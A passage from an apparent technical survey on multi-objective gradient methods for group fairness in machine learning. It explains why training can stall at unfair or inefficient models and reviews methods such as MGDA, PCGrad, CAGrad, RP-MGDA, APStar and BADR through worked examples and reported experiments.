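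A real classifier that has learned nothing can be stationary for the same reason. Equal opportunity can be measured by the squared difference between the groups' losses on people whose correct answer is yes. If the model gives everyone the same score, those losses are equal, so the squared difference and its gradient are both zero, and MGDA would stop before its first step.

### Both stalls in one problem

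Keeping both group losses as objectives and adding the squared gap between them as a third does not prevent descent from stalling at an unfair point. If some weights make the gradients of the group losses cancel, the same weights still work with a weight of zero on the new objective. Adding an objective can therefore create stationary points but never remove any.

In the worked example, the three-objective problem has two lines of stationary models. One is the Pareto set, where y = 0 and t runs from 0 to 2. The other is every model with t = 1.25, for any y. The lines cross at the equal-loss point, the designer's target, but training stops at whichever line it reaches first.

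When MGDA starts from (0.3, 1), adding the squared gap as an objective moves its endpoint only from t = 0.3 to about t = 0.33. On this path MGDA gives positive weight to A's loss and the squared gap, so both fall by the same amount, about 0.98. The squared gap falls from 14.44 to about 13.46, which leaves a gap of about 3.67.

Kamani and colleagues identified both stalls in 2021 in a problem with two objectives and 20 parameters. Each objective has the form

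1 − e^(−(squared distance from a fixed point) ÷ s²)

where s is a constant that controls how quickly the objective rises away from its minimum. The two fixed points are on opposite sides of the origin, so the objectives conflict.

Kamani and colleagues wanted a trade-off where the first objective times a chosen number equals the second times another. If the two numbers are the same, the two losses must be equal. To steer training there, they added a third objective that is zero when the two products are equal and positive otherwise. To compute it, they used the exponential function to turn the products into proportions that add up to 1, then measured how far these were from equal proportions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They then followed common descent directions for all three objectives.

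One run started close to the desired trade-off and reached it before reaching the front. The third objective's gradient was then zero, so training stopped even though both original objectives could still have fallen. Another run started far from the desired trade-off and reached the front first. The gradients of the original objectives cancelled there, so training stopped at the wrong trade-off. Kamani and colleagues point out that both endpoints are stationary for the three objectives, which is where the theory predicts the algorithm will stop. They fix the problem by changing which objectives the method follows when it detects either case.

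The two runs show that both stalls can occur, but not how often. In the same paper, Kamani and colleagues tested the plain method on the Adult Income and COMPAS data, using a linear classifier with the overall loss and the equal-opportunity gap as objectives. The method gave the groups equal or nearly equal true positive rates, with accuracy close to that of ordinary training. The starting point may have helped, because a run that starts with a small gap cannot widen it without raising one of the objectives.

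### Later methods

Several later methods combine the gradients differently, but their endpoints still depend on the starting point. The simplest, used by Kamani and colleagues, scales each gradient to length 1 before finding the shortest average, which stops a short gradient from getting most of the weight. In the worked example, a run that starts at (0.3, 1) now ends at about t = 0.54 instead of t = 0.3. A run that starts at (0.3, 0) still stays there, because the scaled gradients, 1 and −1, cancel.

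Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed PCGrad, which changes gradients only when they conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative. It then removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

new g_A = g_A − (g_A·g_B ÷ |g_B|²) g_B

PCGrad does the same for g_B and adds the results. At (0.3, 1) the gradients do not conflict, so it begins by descending on the sum of the losses, towards t = 1. Closer to the front they do conflict, the path bends downwards, and the run ends at about t = 0.68. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the subtraction reduces both to zero. Yu and colleagues prove that for two convex losses, PCGrad converges either to a point where this happens or to the minimum of the summed loss.

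They expect the early stop to be rare in practice, because training estimates gradients from small random batches of data, and two noisy gradients are almost never exactly opposite. The worked example partly supports this. Suppose the y entries of the two gradients at (0.3, 0) contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. PCGrad then drifts towards t = 1, but on average its steps in that direction are only about a thirtieth as long as steps on the summed loss. Noise can therefore keep PCGrad from stopping, but progress may be so slow that the training run ends before it makes a meaningful difference.

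Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) proposed CAGrad in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* to remove the dependence on the starting point. CAGrad computes the gradient of the equally weighted average loss and considers every update whose distance from that gradient is at most c times the gradient's length, where the designer chooses c. Among those updates, it takes the one that gives the least-improved objective the largest gain.

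At (0.3, 0) in the worked example, the average gradient is −1.4 in the t direction. If c is 0.5, the update must be between −2.1 and −0.7. CAGrad uses −0.7, which raises A's loss the least. A step of size 0.1 against this update raises t to 0.37, which increases A's loss from 0.09 to 0.137 and reduces B's from 3.89 to 3.66. Because c is below 1, the update cannot be zero while the average loss has a nonzero gradient. If c were 1 or more, the update could be zero, and the run could stop at any Pareto stationary point.

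The table shows where each method ends in the worked example if it takes small steps. The numbers in brackets are the final losses for A and B.

| Method | Final t from (0.3, 1) | Final t from (1.7, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 0.3 (0.09, 3.89) | 1.7 (2.89, 1.09) |
| MGDA with gradients scaled to length 1 | 0.54 (0.29, 3.14) | 1.46 (2.14, 1.29) |
| PCGrad | 0.68 (0.47, 2.73) | 1.32 (1.73, 1.47) |
| Descent on the average loss, population weights | 0.4 (0.16, 3.56) | 0.4 (0.16, 3.56) |
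| CAGrad with c = 0.5 | 1 (1, 2) | 1 (1, 2) |

CAGrad avoids depending on the starting point only because it allows one group's loss to rise in order to lower the average. It ends at the minimum of the average loss, so the result is no fairer than the weights in that average. Liu and colleagues note that a designer could replace the average with another main objective, but they did not test this. Their theorem guarantees only that the gradient of the average loss approaches zero. A neural network can have many points where that gradient is zero, and which one CAGrad reaches may again depend on the starting point.

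Liu and colleagues compared the methods from five starting points on a problem with two parameters. MGDA and PCGrad reached the Pareto set every time, but where they reached it depended on the starting point. They then trained a small network to recognise a handwritten digit and an item of clothing in overlapping pictures. Over three runs, PCGrad favoured one task and MGDA the other, while CAGrad with c = 0.2 had the lowest average loss. The noise from training on random batches did not prevent these lopsided results.

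MGDA's results could be very lopsided. On a dataset of indoor scenes, it was the best of the shared models at estimating which way surfaces face, with an average error of 24.9 degrees against 26.3 for CAGrad. But it was the worst at labelling the parts of each scene, scoring 30.5 against 39.8 for CAGrad. In another test, Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier with 500 labelled pictures and two auxiliary tasks. Adding MGDA to an existing method cut its accuracy on the main task from 67.1% to 49.3%. These objectives were tasks rather than groups of people, but MGDA uses only the gradients, so it treats both the same way.

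Hu and colleagues show that many methods have this weakness. They prove that training converges to Pareto stationarity whenever each update is a weighted average of the gradients and conflicts with none of them, even if the designer switches between such methods during a run. The theorem does not determine which stationary model the run will reach. Fairness researchers still rely on guarantees of this kind. For example, *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) combines the gradients of prediction error, unfairness and the loss from bad decisions. It chooses its conflict-avoiding rules, including PCGrad, from those with proven convergence to Pareto stationarity.

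Hu and colleagues also tested several non-conflicting methods on the Adult Income data, with prediction loss and smooth versions of the two equalised-odds gaps as objectives. MGDA reached an accuracy of 75.7%, with a gap of 61.0 percentage points in true positive rates and 7.6 in false positive rates. DualProj, which starts from the plain average of the gradients and removes any conflict, reached 79.0%, with gaps of 54.0 and 6.2. DualProj's model therefore dominated MGDA's on all three measures, although MGDA's may still have been stationary for the smooth objectives used in training. Every method in the comparison left a gap of more than 53 points in true positive rates, but the experiment does not show whether a much fairer model of similar accuracy was available.

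## Why training can halt before it reaches the front

Training can also level off at a model that is not efficient. A designer who mistakes the flat loss curves for evidence of a real trade-off may accept avoidable losses.

### False stationary points

Whether the groups' gradients cancel at a model depends only on the losses near that model, but whether the model is efficient depends on every other model in the class. *An Adaptive Projected-Gradient Algorithm for Sample-Average Approximations of Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) gives this as the reason algorithms for non-convex losses usually aim only for Pareto stationary points.

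Suppose we replace y² in both losses of the worked example with a curve that has two valleys, one with height 0 at y = 0 and the other with height 1 at y = 3. At t = 1.25, y = 3, the gradients cancel and both groups have a loss of 2.5625. Both would have a loss of 1.5625 at y = 0, but small downhill steps can't get there because both losses rise before they fall. The same is true for every t from 0 to 2, so the second valley contains a complete false front on which both losses are 1 too high. According to *GaussianPSL*, a method that stops when gradients cancel can keep two models even though one dominates the other.

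Hu and Yu (2025), in *Leveraging Variable Sparsity to Refine Pareto Stationarity in Multi-Objective Optimization*, show that convex losses can have false stationary points too, if they depend on different parameters. Their first example has three losses:

- loss 1: w₀² + w₁²
- loss 2: w₀² + w₂²
- loss 3: w₀² + w₃²

w₀ can be seen as the shared part of a model, and each of the other parameters as a part that serves one group. The only efficient model has every parameter at zero. But if w₀ and w₁ are 0 while w₂ and w₃ are 3, the losses are 0, 9 and 9. The gradient of loss 1 is then zero, which is enough to stop MGDA, so the other two groups get no further training even though only the first has its best model.

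A false stop can also happen when no gradient is zero. In a variant, the shared terms are w₀², (w₀ − 1)² and (w₀ − 2)². Hu and Yu ran MGDA for 1,000 steps from (1.5, 1, 0.1, 0.1), and it ended at (1.5, 1, 0, 0), with losses of 3.25, 0.25 and 0.25. The gradients of losses 2 and 3 cancel there when weighted equally, so MGDA gives loss 1 no weight. Setting w₁ to 0 would still reduce loss 1 to 2.25 without changing the other losses.

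### A refined condition

To fix this, Hu and Yu divide the parameters into blocks and test each block separately. They call a model refined Pareto stationary if, for every block, some weighted average of the gradients is zero, counting only the losses that depend on that block. In the examples above, only loss 1 depends on w₁, so its slope in w₁ must be zero. The slope is not zero at (1.5, 1, 0, 0), so the model there fails.

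Blocks that are too small cause errors of their own. Take the losses (w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² and (w₁ − w₂)² + w₂², for which (0, 0) is the only efficient model. At (1, 1), the second loss has no slope in w₁ and the first has none in w₂, so each parameter passes by itself. Yet lowering both together would reduce both losses. Hu and Yu choose the blocks as follows:

1. Draw a link between each loss and every parameter it depends on.
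2. If some links form a closed loop, merge the parameters on it into one block.
3. Repeat until no loops remain.

Here a loop runs from the first loss to w₁, to the second loss, to w₂ and back to the first loss, so w₁ and w₂ form one block. The three-loss examples have no loops, so each parameter is its own block. Hu and Yu prove that every efficient model passes the refined test and every model that passes is Pareto stationary. If each loss is strictly convex in the blocks it depends on, only efficient models pass. Their algorithm, RP-MGDA, applies MGDA to each block separately.

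In a test with two convex losses and three parameters, MGDA ended at an inefficient model from 372 of 512 starts, while RP-MGDA always reached the front. Hu and Yu also tried making the losses strictly convex by adding a penalty on large parameters. A large penalty moved the results away from the front, and with a small one, training again stopped at inefficient models. In a third test, they predicted California house prices with four objectives that used different but overlapping features. Continuing from MGDA's final model, RP-MGDA improved it in 18 of 20 trials.

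The refined test also rules out the worked example's stall at t = 1.25, y = 1, where the objectives are the average loss and the squared gap. The squared gap depends only on t, so there is no loop, and t and y are separate blocks. Only the average loss depends on y, and its slope with respect to y is 2 at that point, so the model fails the test.

This works only because y does not affect the gap. In most shared models, every parameter affects every group. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) points out that all the parameters then form one block, which makes the refined test the same as the ordinary one. Even sparse links can produce a single block, as happened in Hu and Yu's random problems with 100 losses and 100 parameters once 7% of the possible links were present. The method is therefore most useful for models that give each group some parameters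 of its own.

### Slow learning of the minority

Training can also seem to have stopped when it is only very slow. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues (2025) study ordinary training on the average loss, which they split into a majority part and a minority part. The minority part is small if the minority is small. They call a model a stereotypical predictor if the gradient of the majority part is zero, and a representative predictor if the gradient of the whole average is zero. In the worked example, the stereotypical predictor is at t = 0 and the representative predictor is at t = 0.4, both with y = 0.

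The first of three main findings is that the two kinds of predictor come in close pairs. If τ is small compared with δ, the distance within a pair is at most 4τ/δ, where τ bounds the gradient and curvature of the minority part and δ is the least curvature of the majority part near its stationary points. In linear regression, the distance tends to be small when the minority has few members or its features vary little.

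Almost everywhere, a small step that lowers the average loss also lowers the majority's loss. The exceptions all lie within 2τ/δ of a stationary point of the majority part. In the worked example, they form a disc of radius 0.2 between the stereotypical and representative predictors. No similar guarantee holds for the minority's loss.

The third is a lower bound on the extra training that the minority needs. Suppose a run of linear regression passes through the stereotypical predictor. To shrink the remaining distance to the representative predictor to a fraction ε of its length there, the run needs at least

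extra training time = ln(1/ε) ÷ (largest curvature of the average loss)

where time is the number of steps multiplied by their size, for very small steps. In the worked example the curvature is 2, so covering 99% of the distance takes ln(100) ÷ 2, or about 2.3.

The real delay can be much longer than this minimum, because some parameters hardly affect the average. Suppose B's loss in the worked example also contains (v − 1)², where v is a new parameter that makes no difference to A. Training on the average loss with steps of 0.1 removes 99% of the error in y in 21 steps, but takes 113 steps to do the same for v. If B were 2% of the population instead of 20%, v would take 1,149 steps. For most of that time, the average loss would look almost flat, although raising v would help B at no cost to A. (Bachoc and colleagues' theorems exclude this extreme case, because they assume that the majority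 part curves in every direction near its stationary points.)

One experiment measured the delay in neural networks using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The training data included between 1% and 80% of the 5,000 pictures in one class and all the pictures in the others. The network needed some number of epochs, or passes through the data, to reach 90% accuracy overall, and extra epochs to reach 90% on the reduced class. The table shows the extra epochs as a percentage of the epochs needed to reach 90% overall, averaged over three runs.

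| Network | Parameters | 1% kept | 10% kept | 30% kept | 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 543,000 | 450 | 275 | 166 | 0 |
| ResNet18 | 11 million | 292 | 164 | 113 | 0 |
| ResNet101 | 42 million | 145 | 90 | 64 | 0 |

When only 1% of the reduced class was kept, ResNet18 got almost none of that class right for about 60 epochs. But every network eventually classified at least 90% of the class's pictures correctly without losing its high overall accuracy, so the early plateau was not on the front. Larger networks usually caught up faster. On the Adult Income data, with high-income women (3% of the records) as the minority, the extra training was 416%.

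In another experiment, Bachoc and colleagues trained ResNet18 first on the majority alone and then on everyone. The second stage took 469 epochs on average but changed the network's parameters by only about 0.6% of their overall size. A designer who watched only the parameters could easily conclude that training had finished.

All these accuracies are measured on the training data. Keeping 1% of a class leaves 50 pictures, which a large network can memorise, so longer training may improve accuracy less for new members of the minority than for those in the training data. In their conference slides, Bachoc and colleagues call the measure "catch-up overcost" instead of the paper's "fairness overcost", and the newer name fits better.

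Giving the minority more weight can shorten the delay. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) describes a network that learned two common and two rare handwritten digits. Under ordinary training, the loss on the rare digits rose at first, and accuracy on them improved only after 100 steps. With reweighting, both pairs of digits improved at roughly the same pace.

### Steep valleys

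If one loss is much steeper than the other, plain gradient descent can spend its steps going back and forth across a valley instead of along it. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a problem with two tasks and two parameters. In the upper half of the plane, each task's loss is roughly the logarithm of the distance from a curve. The slope of a logarithm is 1 divided by the distance, so the gradient becomes very large near the curve. The losses in the lower half are smoother and bowl-shaped.

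They ran each method from three starts for 20,000 steps, using Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Plain descent on the summed loss failed to get through the valley from two of the starts, presumably the two in the upper half, since the third began among the bowls. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to conflicting gradients of very different lengths.

When a task's gradient conflicts with any other task's gradient, GradOPS removes the part of it that lies along the others. For two tasks, this is the same correction as in PCGrad. GradOPS then reweights the corrected gradients using a setting α, and negative values favour the task that is improving more slowly. In the paper that introduced it, GradOPS reached the front, and different values of α led to different points on it.

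The published formulas leave some doubt about whether plain descent stopped short of the front. As printed, each task's loss is about −6.6 at the bottom of its own valley but never below −2.5 in the lower half, so a model in the valley could be the best available for one task and so already be on the front. But the formulas contain at least one misprint, and their constants may differ from those used in the experiment.

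A steep loss can delay improvements for both groups even without any conflict between them. Suppose A's loss in the worked example also contains 100u², where u is another parameter. The average loss then contains 80u², so gradient descent is stable only with step sizes below 0.0125. At a step size of 0.01, removing 99% of the error in y takes 228 steps instead of 21, although reducing y helps both groups.

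### Gradients that miss a subgroup

Small random batches can also leave out a subgroup. If the subgroup makes up 1% of the data, a batch of 64 people contains none of its members 53% of the time. Such a batch gives no information about how the model treats the subgroup, and a training step based on it may widen the gap.

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, propose a method called CPT that deals with this by averaging gradients over time. For each objective, it computes

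new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × gradient on the current batch

With a β of 0.85, the last seven batches carry about two-thirds of the weight. Seven batches of 64 would miss the 1% subgroup only about 1% of the time.

CPT also prunes the gradients. MGDA computes its weights from dot products between gradients, and in a network with millions of parameters, small errors in many entries can add up and outweigh the useful part. CPT leaves out parameters whose size is below a chosen fraction of the average, both when it computes the weights and when it updates the model.

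Du and colleagues tested CPT on toxic online comments, with race as the group, and on short biographies from five medical occupations, with gender as the group. They trained each method for six target ratios between the fairness loss and the classification loss. The table shows the hypervolume on test data, where higher is better.

| Method | Comments | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.53 | 0.29 |
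| MGDA from varied starts | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Exact Pareto Optimal Search | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| CPT without averaging | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| CPT without pruning | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| CPT | 0.73 | 0.54 |

Averaging added 0.03 on both datasets, but it did not help at every point. When the target was equal losses, the version without averaging had the smaller equalised-odds gap on both test sets. Pruning added 0.02 on one dataset and subtracted 0.01 on the other, so its benefit is doubtful.

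The averaging weight also affects the trade-off. When Du and colleagues raised β for the fairness gradient from 0.80 to 0.88 and kept the other β at 0.80, the fairness loss fell and the classification loss rose. Some of CPT's advantage may therefore come from giving fairness more influence rather than from catching missed subgroups. Du and colleagues acknowledge that these weights are tedious to tune and may not carry over to other datasets.

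### Random weights as a way out

*APFEx* (Mondal, Ansari and Das, 2025) tries to detect when training has halted and get it moving again. It balances prediction loss against gaps between intersectional groups, such as Black women and white men. It normally uses MGDA or gives more weight to whichever objective is improving least. If the losses barely change for a set number of steps, it draws random weights for the objectives and mixes the resulting update direction with the previous one.

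On the German Credit data, a set of 1,000 loan applications, all the losses stayed flat for a long stretch while the weights fluctuated. The prediction and fairness losses then fell together, so the plateau could not have been on the front. Mondal and colleagues attribute the drop to the random weights, but they do not show the same run without them, so longer training might have been enough. On COMPAS, progress came in bursts, and one fairness loss tended to stall or rise while the other fell, which looks more like a real conflict, at least between those two fairness objectives.

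APFEx can still end at an inefficient model. On COMPAS, two versions had no measured gap and an accuracy of 45.8%, while a third had no gap and an accuracy of 54.2%. The third therefore dominates the other two. The two accuracies add up to 100% and have the same standard deviation, as they would if one classifier always predicted the positive class and the other always predicted the negative class. The heart-disease data show the same pattern, with accuracies of 42.4% and 57.6%. Constant predictions treat all groups alike, so these runs probably reached equality without learning anything useful.

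### Telling the cases apart

A designer can compute each group's gradient on the full training set, since noise from small batches can hide a cancellation, and then find the shortest weighted average of these gradients. Hu and colleagues measure progress by the length of this average, and *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* uses the squared length, computed on the training sample.

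A short average can mean that all the losses are nearly flat, so its length needs to be compared with those of the individual gradients. In the example with the parameter v, ordinary training soon comes close to t = 0.4, y = 0, with v still far too low. If v is still 0, A's gradient has a length of 0.8 and B's about 3.8, while their shortest average has a length of 0.36. Because that average is not zero, both groups can still improve.

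| Cause of the halt | Individual gradients | Shortest average | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conflict on the front | opposed | zero | none |
| Poor valley in non-convex losses | often opposed | zero | none |
| Losses with separate parameters | one may be large but have no weight | zero | none |
| Slow learning of the minority | minority's often larger | above zero | minority improves |
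| Steep valley | one very large | above zero | little, unless the steps change |
| Noisy batches | vary between batches | above zero on full data | uneven progress |

The first three causes can look the same in the last two columns. If the cause is separate parameters, the designer can hold the shared parameters fixed and train each group's own. If it is a poor valley, training from new starts is more useful. Ten starts picked at random from the 512 in Hu and Yu's test would include at least one that led to the front about 96% of the time. But a new endpoint shows that the old model was inefficient only if the new one dominates the old, because two runs can also end at different points on the front.

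The most direct way to check whether training stopped short of the front is to search for a dominating model by minimising the sum of the group losses while capping each loss at its current value. From t = 1.25, y = 1, where both losses are 2.5625, this search leads to t = 1, y = 0, with losses of 1 and 2. Finding such a model proves that training stopped short. With non-convex losses, finding none is weaker evidence, because the search can get stuck in the same valley as the original run. It is therefore worth repeating the search from the endpoints of other runs.

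## Moving along the front to a fair point

A designer who wants a model to be efficient first and as fair as possible second can state both aims as one problem:

minimise unfairness, choosing only among efficient models

Roy and colleagues study this problem for any function a designer might want to minimise, which they call the preference function. In the worked example, if the preference function is the squared gap, the solution is the equal-loss point at t = 1.25. If B's fixed loss is 5 instead of 1, the solution is t = 2, because the equal-loss point at t = 2.25 is not efficient.

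### Why the problem is hard

It takes one calculation to check whether a model meets an ordinary constraint, such as a cap on the gap. To check whether a model is efficient, a designer has to compare it with every other model in the class. The efficient models can also form an awkward shape, even when the losses are simple. Take two parameters, x and y, and the losses

- loss 1: x² + y²
- loss 2: (x − 2)² + 4(y − 1)²

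Both losses are convex. With a weight of w on loss 2 and 1 − w on loss 1, the best model is x = 2w, y = 4w ÷ (1 + 3w). As w goes from 0 to 1, the best model traces a curve from (0, 0) through (1, 0.8) to (2, 1). The point halfway between the two ends, (1, 0.5), is not on the curve. Its losses are 1.25 and 2, and the efficient model at (0.8, 0.727) dominates it with losses of 1.17 and 1.74. So averaging the parameters of two efficient models can give an inefficient one. Roy and colleagues show that with three losses of this kind, the Pareto set can also have sharp corners.

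In general the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size. Roy and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Fülöp that this holds even when the preference is linear. The difficulty comes from having many objectives. With two groups and convex losses, a designer can try weights in steps of 0.1, which takes 11 training runs, but the same grid for ten groups takes 92,378. Most methods therefore look for a stationary point of the preference, where no small move along the Pareto set improves it.

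### Which way the Pareto set runs

At (1, 0.8), the gradient of loss 1 is (2, 1.6) and that of loss 2 is (−2, −1.6). They cancel with equal weights, as they should at an efficient model. Both lie along (1, 0.8), but the Pareto set runs in a different direction. As w rises, x grows at a rate of 2 and y at a rate of 0.64, so the set runs along (1, 0.32).

We could not have worked that out from these two gradients alone. If loss 2 were (x − 2)² + (y − 1.6)², its gradient at (1, 0.8) would still be (−2, −1.6), but the Pareto set would be a straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1.6), which does run in the direction (1, 0.8).

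The difference matters once a designer has a preference. Suppose unfairness is 1 + 0.32x − y. On the original, curved Pareto set, it is lowest at (1, 0.8), where it equals 0.52. On the straight one, it keeps falling until (2, 1.6), where it equals 0.04. A stopping test that uses only the gradients at (1, 0.8) receives the same numbers in both cases. To avoid ever rejecting a true optimum, it must accept (1, 0.8) in both, which is wrong in the second. Roy and colleagues prove that any test that uses only the gradients at a point and accepts every true optimum must also accept practically every Pareto stationary point.

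Their theorem covers only preferences whose gradient is not a combination of the losses' gradients. This excludes an important case for fairness, the gap between two group losses, because its gradient is B's gradient minus A's. Giving B more weight lowers B's loss and raises A's, so the sign of the gap is enough to decide which group should get more weight. The theorem does apply to measures that the group losses do not determine, such as a gap in selection rates.

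For those measures, Roy and colleagues give a formula with second derivatives. For two losses it becomes

change in the model per unit of weight moved from loss 1 to loss 2 = H⁻¹(g₁ − g₂)

Here g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two losses, and H is the weighted average of their matrices of second derivatives, which describe how sharply each loss curves. At (1, 0.8) with equal weights, H has 2 and 5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and g₁ − g₂ is (4, 3.2). Dividing 4 by 2 and 3.2 by 5 gives (2, 0.64), the correct direction.

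Moving 0.1 of the weight to loss 2 should therefore lead to about (1.2, 0.864), which is close to the exact answer of (1.2, 0.857). A step of the same width along the gradients would lead to (1.2, 0.96), with losses of 2.36 and 0.65. The efficient model at (1.26, 0.872) has losses of 2.35 and 0.61, so it dominates that point.

Roy and colleagues use this formula in a method that alternates between two steps. The first step trains the model almost to the minimum for the current weights. The second uses the formula to construct an upper bound on the preference as a function of the weights, then moves to the weights that minimise this bound. If the losses are strongly convex and smooth enough, the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the error may take four times as many rounds.

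For a network with a million parameters, the matrix H of second derivatives has a trillion entries. Ma, Du and Matusik (2020), in *Efficient Continuous Pareto Exploration in Multi-Task Learning*, avoid computing all of H by using an iterative solver that needs only the product of H with one vector at a time. Each product takes time proportional to the number of parameters, and about 50 products were usually enough to find a good direction, even in networks with millions of parameters. From each efficient network, they take a step in that direction and then retrain to get back to the front. They explored trade-offs between tasks rather than looking for a fair point, but their work shows that the formula is usable at that scale.

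### Raising the weight of the worst-off group

A designer can find the minimax point without second derivatives. When the losses are convex, the minimax point minimises some weighted sum of the group losses, so the designer needs to find those weights. In the worked example, group B's weight has to rise from its population share of 0.2 to 0.625.

With two groups, the designer can easily find the right weight by halving the range of possible weights after each training run, because the gap shrinks steadily as B's weight rises. Ten runs are enough to find the weight to within 0.001. With three or more groups, there is no single range to halve.

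Martinez and colleagues propose an algorithm called APStar for the general case. It repeats three steps:

1. Train the model on the current weighted sum.
2. Mark every group whose loss is at or above the smallest worst-group loss found so far.
3. Move the weights part of the way towards the marked groups, and take smaller steps the longer the search goes without an improvement.

To see why this works, suppose the best model so far has a B weight of 0.6, which gives losses of 1.44 for A and 1.64 for B. A better model needs both losses below 1.64. B's loss is below 1.64 when the B weight is above 0.6, and A's loss is below 1.64 when the B weight is below about 0.64, so the better models have B weights between these two values. Martinez and colleagues prove that once a group's loss is below the target, moving weight towards that group keeps it there. Adding weight to whichever groups miss the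 target is therefore a sensible way to search for weights that meet it for every group.

In the example, steps start at half the distance and return to that size after every improvement. B's weight goes from 0.2 to 0.6, then overshoots to 0.8 and returns to 0.53. After nine updates, it is 0.622 and the worst loss is 1.571, compared with a minimum of 1.5625.

In simulations with randomly generated ranges, APStar needed far fewer steps than drawing weights at random, and it was also faster than multiplicative weights, a standard method. Multiplicative weights multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × the group's loss), where η sets the step size, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If η is 0.1 and the model is fully retrained each time, this method raises B's weight in the worked example from 0.2 to 0.26, 0.32 and 0.38, and the weight approaches 0.625 from below.

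Martinez and colleagues also applied APStar to the HAM10000 dataset, which has over 10,000 images of seven types of skin lesion. They treated each type as a group, and the groups ranged from about 1% to 67% of the images. The squared error on the worst-served type was 1.38 with ordinary training, 0.64 with equal weight on every type and 0.56 with APStar. The average error over all images rose from 0.31 with ordinary training to 0.41 with equal weights and 0.49 with APStar. As in their hospital experiment, equal weights brought most of the gain. For this test they estimated the required probabilities once and then computed the best predictor directly for each new set of weights, so they didn't have to retrain the network at every update.

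Group distributionally robust optimisation has a similar aim. It looks for the model that minimises

the highest weighted sum of the group losses, over all the weights in an allowed set

If every set of weights is allowed, the highest weighted sum puts all the weight on the worst-off group, and the answer is the minimax point. Tanji and colleagues note a common complaint that minimax can focus too much on one group when there are many. Restricting the allowed weights reduces this problem. In the worked example, if B's weight can be at most 0.5, the answer is t = 1, with losses of 1 and 2.

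Tanji and colleagues state that every solution of this problem is efficient when the group losses are convex. The claim needs a stronger condition, because convex losses can leave ties. For example, if one group's loss is p² and another's is q² + 1, the smallest possible worst loss is 1. Any p between −1 and 1 achieves it when q = 0, but only p = 0 is efficient. Strictly convex losses rule out such ties.

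Reweighting also works only if weighted sums can reach the target. Martinez and colleagues argue that they can for neural networks, even though the losses are not convex in the parameters. A large enough network can reproduce the average of two other networks' predictions, and standard losses are convex in the predictions, so the front is convex. Kamani and colleagues object that a convex front is a strong condition that often fails. Martinez and colleagues' argument assumes a network of unlimited size, so it is weaker for small networks. Training may also fail to find the best model for given weights, whatever the network's size.

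### Following a chosen ratio

Kamani and colleagues let the designer choose a ratio between the objectives instead. Their method, PB-PDO, adds an extra objective that is zero when the ratio is right. To escape the two stalls that common descent can then run into, it has two switching rules:

- If the gradient of the extra objective is almost zero, the ratio is already right, so the method follows the original objectives alone.
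- If the common descent direction is very short compared with the gradient of the extra objective, the model is on the front at the wrong ratio, so the method follows the extra objective alone.

Both rules work in the example if the squared gap is the extra objective. The first rule applies at t = 1.25, y = 1, so the method ignores the gap, and y falls to 0 while t stays the same. The second rule applies at t = 0.3, y = 0, so the method lowers the gap without regard to A's loss, and t rises to 1.25.

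In the second case the path stays exactly on the Pareto set, but only because both group losses in the worked example curve equally in every direction. In the example with the curved Pareto set, a step under the second rule goes along the gradients towards (1.2, 0.96) and leaves the set. From there, a common descent direction exists again, and following it brings the model back to the set. PB-PDO therefore moves along a front by repeatedly stepping off it and returning.

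This movement helps trace the front because every model along the way is a candidate. Kamani and colleagues ran PB-PDO ten times on the Adult Income data, each time with a different ratio. They used logistic regression, with the overall loss and the equal-opportunity gap between men and women as objectives. They kept the models that no other collected model dominated, which left more than 15,000. Many of these must be nearly identical, because they are successive steps of the same ten runs, so the number is a better measure of how finely the runs cover the front than of how much of it they cover.

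Setting a ratio is also an indirect way to ask for fairness. If the objectives in the worked example are the average loss and the gap, a ratio of one to one gives t = 0.96, where both objectives equal about 1.155. To get a smaller gap, the designer has to raise the gap's number in the ratio without knowing what the average loss will be.

Kamani and colleagues prove convergence only for the basic method, without the extra objective or the switching rules, so they give no guarantee for PB-PDO. Roy and colleagues' theorem does not rule one out, because the extra objective depends only on the other objectives' values.

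### Learning the weights for any fairness measure

In January 2026, Tanji and colleagues published BADR, which searches the group-loss front for the model that does best on whatever fairness measure the designer supplies. They developed it partly because they had found, on employment records, that fairness penalties produced models that were not on this front.

In the example with the curved Pareto set, the best model with equal weights on the two losses is (1, 0.8), with losses of 1.64 and 1.16 and an unfairness of 0.52. Adding the unfairness measure, 1 + 0.32x − y, to the objective moves the minimum to (0.84, 1). Unfairness falls to 0.27, but the losses rise to 1.71 and 1.35. The penalty moves the model off the Pareto set because it pulls in a direction that is not a combination of the losses' gradients. BADR would stay at (1, 0.8), because no efficient model is fairer.

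BADR is a bilevel method, meaning that it solves one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem finds the model that minimises the weighted sum of group losses, and the outer problem adjusts the weights to make that model fairer. Solving the inner problem completely after every adjustment would be slow, so the main algorithm makes one small update to each of three quantities in turn:

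1. The model takes a gradient step on the current weighted sum.
2. An auxiliary vector v moves closer to −H⁻¹ × (gradient of the unfairness measure).
3. Each group's weight falls in proportion to the dot product of v with that group's gradient, and the algorithm then adjusts the weights so that none is negative and they add up to 1.

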